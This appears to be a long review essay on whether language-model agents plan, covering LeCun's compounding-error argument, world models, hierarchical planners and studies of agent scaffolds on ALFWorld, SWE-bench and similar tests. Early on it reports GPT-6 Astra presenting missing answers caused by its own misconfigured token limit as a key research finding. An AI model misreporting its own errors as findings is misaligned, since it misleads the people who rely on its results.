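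In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's researchers marked each of the models' results against the requirements they would apply to an employee. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. This is a failure to work out the details of a coarse step, although Hong and colleagues did not test where in the process it occurred.

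Newer models did not close the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models reached the standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's combined index of benchmarks.

The comparison criterion is harder to meet without a goal test, because comparing two plans requires some way to tell which result would be better. A PDDL goal provides one. Without such a goal, the model has to judge the results itself, and if it misjudges them, it has no good basis for choosing between plans, even if it predicts accurately what each would lead to.

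Some shortcomings on these tasks don't concern planning. Fable 5.1, for example, crammed too much information into a chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, possibly because of poor visual judgement. A more relevant case is a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. No program checked the steps of this experiment, whereas a PDDL validator rejects a plan at the first action whose preconditions don't hold.

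## The argument that generating one token at a time rules out long plans

GPT-5's 1,729-step plan for the lift must have run to thousands of tokens, and a single impossible action would have made it fail. Yann LeCun's well-known argument implies that a system that writes one token at a time should almost never produce a valid plan that long. LeCun invented a kind of neural network widely used for images and was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years before leaving to build a different kind of AI at his own company, AMI Labs, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

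### Three premises

Benzon, in *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, quotes the abstract of LeCun's 2022 position paper of that name, which asks how machines could learn to represent plans at several levels of abstraction. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, explains why he thinks language models can't do this. The case has three main premises:

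1. Errors compound. Every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so a long answer is almost certain to be wrong.
2. Nothing in the system predicts the consequences of its actions.
3. Nothing in the system searches for a plan, first over coarse steps and then over finer ones.

Another objection in the slides is that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, but a model that writes out its reasoning can do more computation in total because it generates more tokens.

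LeCun has since shifted his criticism of language models mostly to their handling of the physical world. In 2024 he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things they are not good at. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that they do very well at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him calling them "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video. He still maintains his point about planning, and told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that he could not understand how people can build agents that don't predict the results of their actions.

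The concession about mathematics and programming weakens the first premise. Proofs and programs are long, and one wrong step can ruin them, so compounding errors should do the most damage there.

### The planner LeCun proposes

LeCun's design separates jobs that a language model does with one network. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model predicts the state that an imagined sequence of actions would lead to, and a cost module measures how far that state is from the goal. An actor module then searches for the sequence with the lowest cost:

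minimise C(sₙ) over a₀, …, aₙ₋₁, where sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

Here F is the world model, sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action and C is the cost. Additional costs, which LeCun calls guardrails, penalise unsafe states along the way. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the current task.

The world model uses a design called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), which predicts an abstract representation of the future rather than every detail. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* includes a passage from the 2022 paper in which LeCun describes JEPA's ability to ignore whatever is hard to predict as an advantage.

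For long tasks he stacks several world models. The higher ones predict further ahead and in less detail, and each state they predict becomes a goal for the level below. In his example, someone in an office at New York University wants to go to Paris. The top level plans how to reduce the distance to Paris, and its first step is to get to the airport. The next level plans how to reduce the distance to the airport, and its plan is to go down to the street and take a taxi. Whether to hail the taxi or call one matters only at that level.

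This is hierarchical planning in Cohen's narrower sense, like ABSTRIPS, except that the system would learn its levels from data. It would also meet all five criteria for planning and hierarchy by construction. A language model has no separate part for any of these jobs, but that alone doesn't rule out that it learns to do them in training.

### The arithmetic of compounding errors

LeCun's formula for the first premise is

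P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the chance of a fatal error at each step and n is the number of steps. LeCun counts tokens, but the formula works the same way for an agent's actions. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of success is about 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length H at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

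H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows tasks about ten times as long. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement on a test of short questions, but it can turn failure into frequent success on a task of several hundred steps. So even if every assumption behind the formula holds, the maximum feasible length depends on the error rate, and error rates have been falling.

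### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, that the system never corrects them, and that each one is fatal.

Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps on average, but makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of the steps in the other half. It then completes 57% of 100-step tasks and 50% of 1,000-step tasks. If its error rate were 1% on every task, it would complete only 0.004% of the 1,000-step tasks. The difference arises because the errors cluster in the harder tasks. Real errors probably cluster too, since a model that misunderstands a problem tends to make several related mistakes.

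Correcting errors changes the result just as much. In the web-shop example, a bad edit would have made a test fail, and the agent could have tried again. If an agent catches and repairs nine of every ten errors, a 1% error rate falls to roughly 0.1%, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to about 37%. Some errors, such as searching the wrong folder, only lose the agent a little time, though it may not recover from deleting the only copy of a file.

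You could defend the formula by defining an error as a token after which no correct answer is possible. Then errors are fatal and beyond correction by definition, but they also become much rarer. A model that writes a wrong sum in its reasoning and then "wait, that's wrong" has not made an error in this sense, because it can still reach the right answer. The rate also has no reason to stay the same from one token to the next. Without assuming independence or a constant rate, the most you can say is

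P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

where eₜ is the chance of a fatal error at step t if there has been none before. This is always true, but it doesn't imply that long answers fail. If the only real risk is a 20% chance of choosing a hopeless approach at the start, the system succeeds 80% of the time, however long the task. LeCun's conclusion needs the further claim that eₜ never falls below some minimum, and the formula gives no reason to believe that.

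### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues measured error rates in practice. To separate planning from execution, they designed a task that gives the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. The plan is the one or more words the model receives in each turn, whose numbers it looks up and adds to a running total.

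With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would need to be about 4.5% to produce that result, far above the rate on the first turn. The error rate therefore rose after the first turn, so the assumption of a constant rate fails here in a way that strengthens LeCun's conclusion.

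To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the models made at turn 100, so the length of the text was not the only problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

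This is the best evidence for something like LeCun's first premise, because it connects the failure to next-token prediction. But the effect disappeared when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. Their input also omitted the reasoning from earlier turns, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing old turns from the input also helped models that did not write out their reasoning, so part of the improvement may come from keeping a model's mistakes out of its input. However, an agent can't always discard its history, and asking models to check their earlier answers did not fully solve the problem.

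Sinha and colleagues then gave models all the words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six words without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. A network can in theory add many numbers in parallel, so the researchers also tested the models on multiplying 2 × 2 matrices, where the order matters. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, which again helped a great deal.

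The task is artificial, and working agents can fail in many more ways. Using other researchers' notes on failed agent runs, Sinha and colleagues estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These estimates involve considerable judgement. The controlled experiment supports the narrower point that a model may fail a long task because of errors in execution, in which case the failure is not evidence about whether it could have made the plan.

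### A million moves without an error

The most direct answer to the compounding-error argument also used the Tower of Hanoi, where models had failed at around eight disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not produce long reasoning before it answers.

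Their program called the model separately for every move. Each prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the position after it. The program passed that position to the next call, so no call saw the history of the run. For each move the program collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If a model is wrong with probability e and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the right answer wins by k votes is

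1 / (1 + (e / (1 − e))ᵏ)

At one error per 1,000 answers and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves is about 99.9%, compared with less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ without voting. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would not need many more votes per step.

Voting depends on errors being independent, because a mistake the model makes every time will win the vote. Meyerson and colleagues found that unusually long or wrongly formatted answers were more often wrong, and that accepting them led to many more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Their program therefore discarded such answers, though one move still took 18 rounds. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, voting brought only a small improvement, perhaps because each answer depended on the same history.

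The run shows that a system built from a token generator can keep its overall error rate extremely low over a million steps. LeCun allowed that a major redesign might fix the problem, and the voting program could count as one, though it left the model itself unchanged.

The run is not evidence of planning. The designers acknowledge that they supplied the strategy and decided that one move should count as one step. Each call only had to apply a rule to the current position. The small steps were also essential. By the designers' formula, at one error per 1,000 moves, asking each call for 10,000 moves would multiply the cost by about 22,000. For most real tasks, someone or something has to find suitable steps first.

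### Whether a model knows what its actions lead to

LeCun's second premise concerns world models, which he defined in a talk at Brown University (2026) as systems that take the current state of the world and an imagined action and predict the next state. Others use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers video generators and simulators, and that even a policy can contain an implicit world model.

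*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) seemed to show that next-token training produces a poor world model. The researchers trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a series of turns. One model trained on 91 million random routes, and 99% of the turns it chose were legal. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its routes, the map looked little like Manhattan. Forcing the taxi off course also made the model perform much worse.

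Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's internal activity and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the position stored in the model to an intersection next to the destination, the model's next turn led to the destination at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. When they inserted an intersection and then gave the model a turn, the correct next intersection became the most active for 77% of streets.

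The failures instead occurred because the network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions. On unusually long rides, the signal for the current position became weak enough for a wrong intersection to interfere. In Vafa and colleagues' map test, the shortest route to the destination was typically 32 moves, compared with 9 for training rides. Even so, the model reached 81% of the destinations and made an illegal turn on only 8.5% of rides. Strengthening the signal for the true position made illegal turns much less likely, which suggests that the map was accurate but the model sometimes failed to track its position on it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds that one-way streets can lead to dead ends, so completing a long route tests planning as well as the map.

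The taxi model therefore meets LeCun's definition reasonably well, since it has information about which intersection a turn leads to from a given position. It is less clear whether the model uses this information to plan. Beckmann and colleagues found that it chooses turns by combining two signals, one for the legal moves and one for the compass direction of the destination. Erasing the compass signal left its turns legal but made distant destinations very hard to reach. This account doesn't include trying out routes before taking one. The model seems to use its map to keep track of where it is, which falls short of the prediction criterion.

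### A proof that general agents contain world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, its policy must contain a world model, no matter how developers built or trained the agent.

The goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then anyone who can query the policy can calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

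|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if an action works half the time and an agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals with 101 subgoals, the estimate is off by at most 0.07. With two subgoals, the limit on the error is 0.75, which is too loose to be useful.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose you want to know how often a lever opens a door. You give the agent the goal of either pulling the lever ten times and seeing the door open at most three times, or pulling it ten times and seeing the door open more than three times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, and its first action can reveal which one it chose. By changing the number three and noting where the agent's choice switches, you can estimate the probability that a pull opens the door.

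The conditions are strict, and language-model agents often fall outside them.

| Condition of the theorem | How an agent's work can differ |
|---|---|
| The environment has finitely many states, and its rules don't change | Other people update the software while the agent is using it |
| The agent observes the whole state | A coding agent sees only the files it has opened |
| Every state is reachable from every other | The agent deletes a file that has no backup |
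| The agent comes close to the best possible result on every goal in the set | It does well on average but always fails at certain tasks |

Some of these conditions may matter less than they appear to. The proof uses only a small set of goals. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that don't see the whole state.

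A second theorem covers agents that pursue only goals they must reach with their next action. Such an agent can act perfectly and still reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. Training on next-token prediction doesn't by itself put an agent in this group, because the theorem classifies agents by the goals they can reach, whatever their training target was. An agent that repairs a bug over 36 steps falls outside the group because its goal lies well beyond its next action.

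Richens and colleagues state that their result shows a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. A lookup table for chess with a section for every goal would satisfy the theorem, so you could extract a world model from it even though the table predicts nothing. The theorem therefore counts against the claim that a competent, general agent could lack information about the consequences of its actions. It doesn't show whether the agent uses this information before it acts, or whether the information is stored in the network, the written reasoning or both together.

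### Searching over coarse steps

LeCun and his collaborators have now built a small version of the planner he described. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained stacks of world models from images and actions. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot must get through a maze. The top level searches for coarse steps whose predicted result is close to the goal, and the first predicted state becomes the target for the level below. The lowest level chooses the robot's movements, and after carrying out some of them, the system observes the scene again and replans.

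A single-level planner succeeded in 18% of attempts and a three-level one in 73%, with less computation. The higher levels had kept the robot's position but lost most of the information about its legs, although nobody had specified which details to drop. To test whether dropping details mattered, the researchers also tried a hierarchy that planned further ahead at each level but used the same representation throughout. In the maze, the full version succeeded nearly twice as often. More levels did not always help. Four did worse than three in the maze, and three performed poorly in a task of pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

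Zhang and colleagues point out that errors also compound in a single-level world model, because it has to predict many small steps in a row. Compounding therefore affects any system that takes a long series of steps, whether or not it uses tokens. Their remedy is to take fewer, larger steps at the top level and to check the plan against new observations. An agent that writes a short list of subgoals and reads the output of each command could benefit in the same way.

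For language models, the third premise has held up better than the other two. No experiment has yet shown a language model internally predicting the results of several coarse plans and choosing between them. But the premise is about what the design lacks, and training can add abilities that nobody designed, such as the graph search in Saparov and colleagues' transformers and the subgoals in Kobayashi and colleagues' networks. A language model can also compare several approaches in its written reasoning, which would be a search over coarse steps if the text guided the choice.

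## What agent scaffolds add to planning

A model can compare several approaches in its reasoning and then ignore the comparison when it acts. A scaffold can prevent this, because its code controls what the model reads and what happens to the text the model writes. The code can make the model plan before it acts, give it one subgoal at a time, or run several plans and keep the best result. Researchers have measured how much these methods help and how often models follow a plan without them.

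### Four designs on one task

In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent might have to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can without knowing where the tomato is. It types commands such as "go to fridge 1" and receives a line of text in return. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of running a model on tasks like this one.

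The simplest design is ReAct, the loop from the web-shop example, in which the model receives the result of each action before choosing the next. The model might open the fridge, find no tomato, and then find one on the countertop. It might then heat the tomato in the microwave and take it to the garbage can.

In a plan-then-execute design, the code first prompts the model for a complete plan: go to the fridge, open it, take the tomato, heat it in the microwave, and put it in the garbage can. The model then carries out the plan step by step. In the strictest version the plan can't change, so if the tomato is on the countertop, the agent goes to the microwave with nothing to heat. In a more flexible version, the code calls the model after every step to revise the remaining steps.

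An orchestrator with workers adds levels to the plan. The model acts as the orchestrator and splits the task into finding the tomato, heating it and throwing it away, and it can split these subgoals again. The code then calls the model as a worker for each of the lowest subgoals, and the orchestrator combines the results. The worker that heats the tomato doesn't need information about the garbage can.

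In the search design, the model writes up to four complete plans. For example, one plan might be to look for the tomato in the fridge, and another to look on the countertop. The code resets the kitchen before running each plan. An automated judge without access to the official result then scores the runs against criteria drawn from the task description and picks one.

| Design | What the model decides | What the code fixes |
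|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Each action and when to stop | The loop, the possible actions and the step limit |
| Plan then execute | The steps and how to carry out each one | Planning comes first, and the plan either can or can't change later |
| Orchestrator with workers | The subgoals and the actions for each | The levels, the maximum size of the tree and which subgoal each worker receives |
| Search | The candidate plans and the actions in each | Each plan gets a fresh start, and a judge chooses among the results |

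Only the search design guarantees a comparison of alternatives, but it compares them after the agent has tried them. The agent doesn't have to predict that the fridge contains no tomato, because it can open the fridge, fail to find one and start again in a reset kitchen. This also works for repairing a bug, since a program can copy the files and discard the copy. It doesn't work once the agent has done something it can't undo, such as sending an email.

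### How often models keep to a plan they have written

Oota and colleagues studied what models do when nothing enforces a plan. The models chose a type of plan, wrote it, and then worked in the ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in the prompt. A program matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions and counted the plan as kept if all the steps it could check appeared in the planned order, even with other actions in between. The study used ALFWorld, two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects.

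| Test | Model | All plans kept | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.4% | 36.7% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 21.5% | 49.6% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.6% | 39.2% | 31.2% | 10.0% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 36.1% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 13.4% | 12.7% |
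| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.4% | 25.6% | 15.5% | 21.2% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 13.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.9% | 68.7% | 64.1% | 45.0% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 42.2% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 61.4% | 65.9% | 53.9% | 52.3% |

Outside WebArena, every model broke more than half of its plans. Models kept fewer of the longer plans, partly because one missed step breaks a plan. An agent that follows each step with a probability of 0.8 would keep 37% of plans with 4.5 steps, matching DeepSeek-V4's result on ALFWorld, and 23% of plans with 6.5 steps, close to DeepSeek-V4's 21%. Gemma-4 declined much faster. At the per-step rate implied by its result on the shorter ALFWorld plans, it would have kept 36% of plans with six or seven steps, but it kept only 5%.

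Models had particular trouble with hierarchical plans. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4 kept 49% of its step-by-step plans but fewer than 1% of its hierarchical ones. However, the hierarchical plans were more than twice as long, which may explain much of the difference.

In one run of the tomato task, the agent wrote a fridge plan and a countertop plan, both ending at the garbage can. It looked in the fridge, found the tomato on the countertop and took it to the microwave. It then kept opening and closing the microwave, heating the tomato and taking it out. After 20 actions it still hadn't gone to the garbage can, so it had evidently stopped following the plan.

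An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan. For example, it should skip the fridge if it notices the tomato on the countertop. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan. When two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, they agreed on only 71, and the matching program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but it seems safe to say that a written plan often fails the control criterion when it is only part of the prompt.

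### What changes when code enforces the plan

Enforcing a plan in code helped DeepSeek-V4 much more on ALFWorld than on SWE-bench Verified. On ALFWorld, its success rate rose from 0.48 with the plan in the prompt to 0.92 when the code used search on every task. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 0.36 to 0.44 when the code always used an orchestrator with workers.

| How the scaffold ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
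|---|---|---|
| ReAct without a plan | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| ReAct with a plan in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Three ReAct runs, from which a judge picks one | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Plan then execute, with a fixed plan | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Plan then execute, with revisions | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Search | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Whichever enforced design the model chose | 0.72 | 0.42 |

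Search has the advantage of giving the agent three or four attempts at each task. On ALFWorld, though, trying several different plans helped much more than making several attempts without a plan. Three ReAct runs with the same judge reached only 0.53, and even counting a task as solved when any of the three runs succeeded gives only 0.60. On SWE-bench Verified, the best enforced design beat ReAct without a plan by only six percentage points, and on Mind2Web no enforced design clearly improved on ReAct for this model.

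Some of Oota and colleagues' figures are hard to explain if agents do better because they carry out their plans. On SWE-bench Verified, the orchestrator divided a task into nearly 14 parts on average and the workers completed about two, yet this design performed best. On ALFWorld, agents with an orchestrator completed every part of the plan in 37% of tasks but succeeded in 84%. Even when the agent doesn't finish the plan, dividing the task may help because each call to the model gets a smaller job or because the model does more computation in total.

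The gains don't seem to come from better plans either. Another language model rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the outcomes. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 when they were only part of the prompt and 2.53 in the search design, which succeeded almost twice as often. Across individual tasks, the ratings were almost unrelated to success.

Models were also bad at deciding which design suited a task. DeepSeek-V4's choices gave a success rate of 0.72 on ALFWorld, while randomly shuffling those choices among the tasks would have given about 0.75. No model did reliably better than its shuffled choices on any test. There may have been little to gain from choosing better, however, since running the single best design three times did about as well as a perfect choice among all four. When DeepSeek-V4 reasoned before choosing, adding solved examples to the prompt raised its success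 on ALFWorld from 0.66 to 0.81. The examples seem to have made it favour stronger designs in general, while doing little to improve how it matched designs to tasks.

### Plans that developers supply

Many coding agents get their coarse steps from the scaffold's developers. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for bug repair, gives the model a plan to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch, but nothing enforces this order. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of four models in SWE-agent under eight versions of the plan.

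They scored how well each run complied with its plan by combining three measures:

compliance = (phases × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

The first factor is the share of planned phases that appear in the run, and the second is the share that appear in the right order. The third falls below 1 if the agent adds kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has completed two of four phases, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

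Without a plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and for Devstral-small, a coding model, because both still followed much of the standard plan, which they had evidently learned in training. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly went straight from reading the code to patching it, and DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop.

Agents did worse with a bad plan than with no plan. When Liu and colleagues deleted only the reproduction phase from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced and fixed fewer bugs than they did with no plan at all. Deleting the validation phase hurt GPT-5 mini badly because it relied on that phase to catch faulty patches. DeepSeek-R1's losses are harder to interpret because it often wrote commands in a format that the scaffold couldn't run. This happened in 349 runs without the reproduction phase.

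Deleting a phase from the written plan suppressed something the models would otherwise have done, so the plan had a causal influence on their actions. It did not fully control them, however. When Liu and colleagues changed the plan to put bug reproduction after patching, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first.

All four models fixed more bugs when the standard plan was repeated every five steps. This suggests that a plan at the start of the prompt loses influence as error messages and file contents accumulate. DeepSeek-V3 also followed the plan more closely, while the other three followed it about as closely as before.

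In 31 cases across the four models, a model consistently fixed a bug without the plan but failed with it. Often the plan had led the model to write an incorrect test for the bug, and the model then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Liu and colleagues add that a model may have succeeded without the plan because it had seen the correct fix in training.

### Whether the subgoals or the execution fail

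An agent can fail because its coarse plan was wrong or because it carried out a good plan badly. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) separated these causes in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* by giving a model subgoals based on experts' annotations. The 104 tasks, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store, took place on live websites.

Even with these subgoals, GPT-5 nano completed every one in only 38.5% of the plans and solved 36.4% of the tasks. Execution was therefore the main bottleneck. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of its attempts to open a URL directly led to pages that didn't exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse. All three are small, cheap models, so stronger agents may fail for other reasons. The results also depend on a language model's grading.

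The agent's own plans were too detailed, averaging 5.5 subgoals when written in ordinary language, compared with 3.0 in the human plans. The agent succeeded substantially more often when it could replan once after exploring the site, although its new plans resembled the human ones less. Some failures that look like poor execution may therefore come from subgoals the agent chose before it knew what the site allowed.

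A plan can also be wrong for the model that carries it out. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write plans for five other models on ALFWorld. On familiar kinds of task, all five did worse with the plans than without them, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72% to 56%. Tan and colleagues then trained a smaller planner based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each training task, they generated plans at up to three levels of detail, had a model try each one several times, and kept the plan that worked best with the fewest levels. With this planner, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85%. The right amount of detail seems to depend on the task and on the model that executes the plan, which may be why general ratings of plan quality predicted so little in Oota and colleagues' tests.

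### Training the hierarchy into the model

A model can also learn to manage subgoals itself. In *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a single model writes three things at every step: KEEP or SWITCH, the current subgoal, and an action. It copies the previous subgoal after KEEP and writes a new one after SWITCH. A model asked to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet might keep "find the cup" for several steps before switching to "clean the cup". The subgoals work like options in Sutton and colleagues' framework, except that the model can write any subgoal instead of choosing from a fixed set.

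The reward depends only on the final result, so the training program has to estimate which decisions contributed to it. For the choice between KEEP and SWITCH, it compares two expected rewards:

δ = V_high(s) − V_low(s, o)

V_high(s) is the expected reward if the model picks a new subgoal in state s, and V_low(s, o) is the expected reward if it continues with its present subgoal o. The difference, V_high(s) − V_low(s, o), is δ. If the model switches with probability β, a decision to switch gets a score of (1 − β)δ and a decision to keep the subgoal gets −βδ. Suppose the model switches 40% of the time, and would succeed 80% of the time if it switched and 50% if it kept its subgoal. Then δ is 0.3, switching gets 0.18 and keeping gets −0.12, so training makes switching more likely in that state. The subgoals and the actions have separate scores that work on the same principle.

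With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 83.3% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The best earlier training method reached 90.8% and 75.2%. The gains were especially large on tasks with several dependent parts, such as finding two objects in turn and putting both in the same place.

Without further training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld tasks was lower in the three-part format (2.9%) than in the ordinary ReAct format (8.3%). With training, the three-part format raised the success rates of two older methods, from 68.2% to 81.3% and from 86.7% to 91.1%, while a third fell from 71.1% to 69.8%. Peng and colleagues' own method reached 95.3% with the same model.

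Early in training the model switched subgoals often, and later it kept them for several steps, although nobody had told it which subgoals to use. This looks like a hierarchy, but success rates can't show whether the subgoals guide the actions or merely describe them. Researchers would have to change a subgoal and see whether the model's actions change.

### Elaborate scaffolds and simple loops

If scaffolds did much of the planning, the most carefully engineered ones should extend what agents can do. The research organisation METR tested this in February 2026 using its time horizon measure. An agent with a time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that METR estimates would take a human expert four hours.

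METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in plain ReAct and in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, which encourages to-do lists and lets the model start helper agents to search code or plan. It also ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in its own scaffold, Triframe. Before every action, Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. When METR resampled the results many times to allow for chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

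An explicit plan could even hinder an agent. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan and realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, but submitted it instead of trying another approach. METR suggests that the model may be reluctant to uncheck items in its plan.

METR's comparison is limited because its connections to Claude Code and Codex were somewhat rough and its agents worked alone, while people mostly use these scaffolds interactively. The time horizon is also an indirect measure of planning, since a long task may consist of independent parts that require no lookahead.

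Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in success. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most eight percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also tended to fail in its own way, whichever model it ran.

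In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found larger effects on tasks for general assistants. The study compared three scaffolds: ReAct, one that plans before it executes, and one that gives the model the roles of planner, actor and rater. On the harder of two levels, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, with ReAct doing worst. The gap fell to 14 points when runs interrupted by a software fault were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only four to six points. Starace had switched off the models' written reasoning, so the planning designs may have supplied some of the reasoning the models would otherwise have done themselves. The ReAct agents also had different tools, which may account for part of the gap.

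Starace notes that METR treats its time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, because a better scaffold or prompt could raise them. Both the time horizons and every success rate in these studies measure a model together with its scaffold.

A strong reasoning model in a well-built loop may gain little from an elaborate scaffold because it can already write and revise plans. That would explain METR's result, but other results complicate that explanation. On the harder tasks, the gap between scaffolds was larger for Opus 4.7 than for Anthropic's smaller models. Oota and colleagues' models also gained a great deal on ALFWorld, even though they wrote out their reasoning. The ALFWorld gain may have occurred because the scaffold discarded that reasoning after each step, so the plain loop lost any intention the model wrote only in its reasoning, whereas an orchestrator's subgoals stayed in place.

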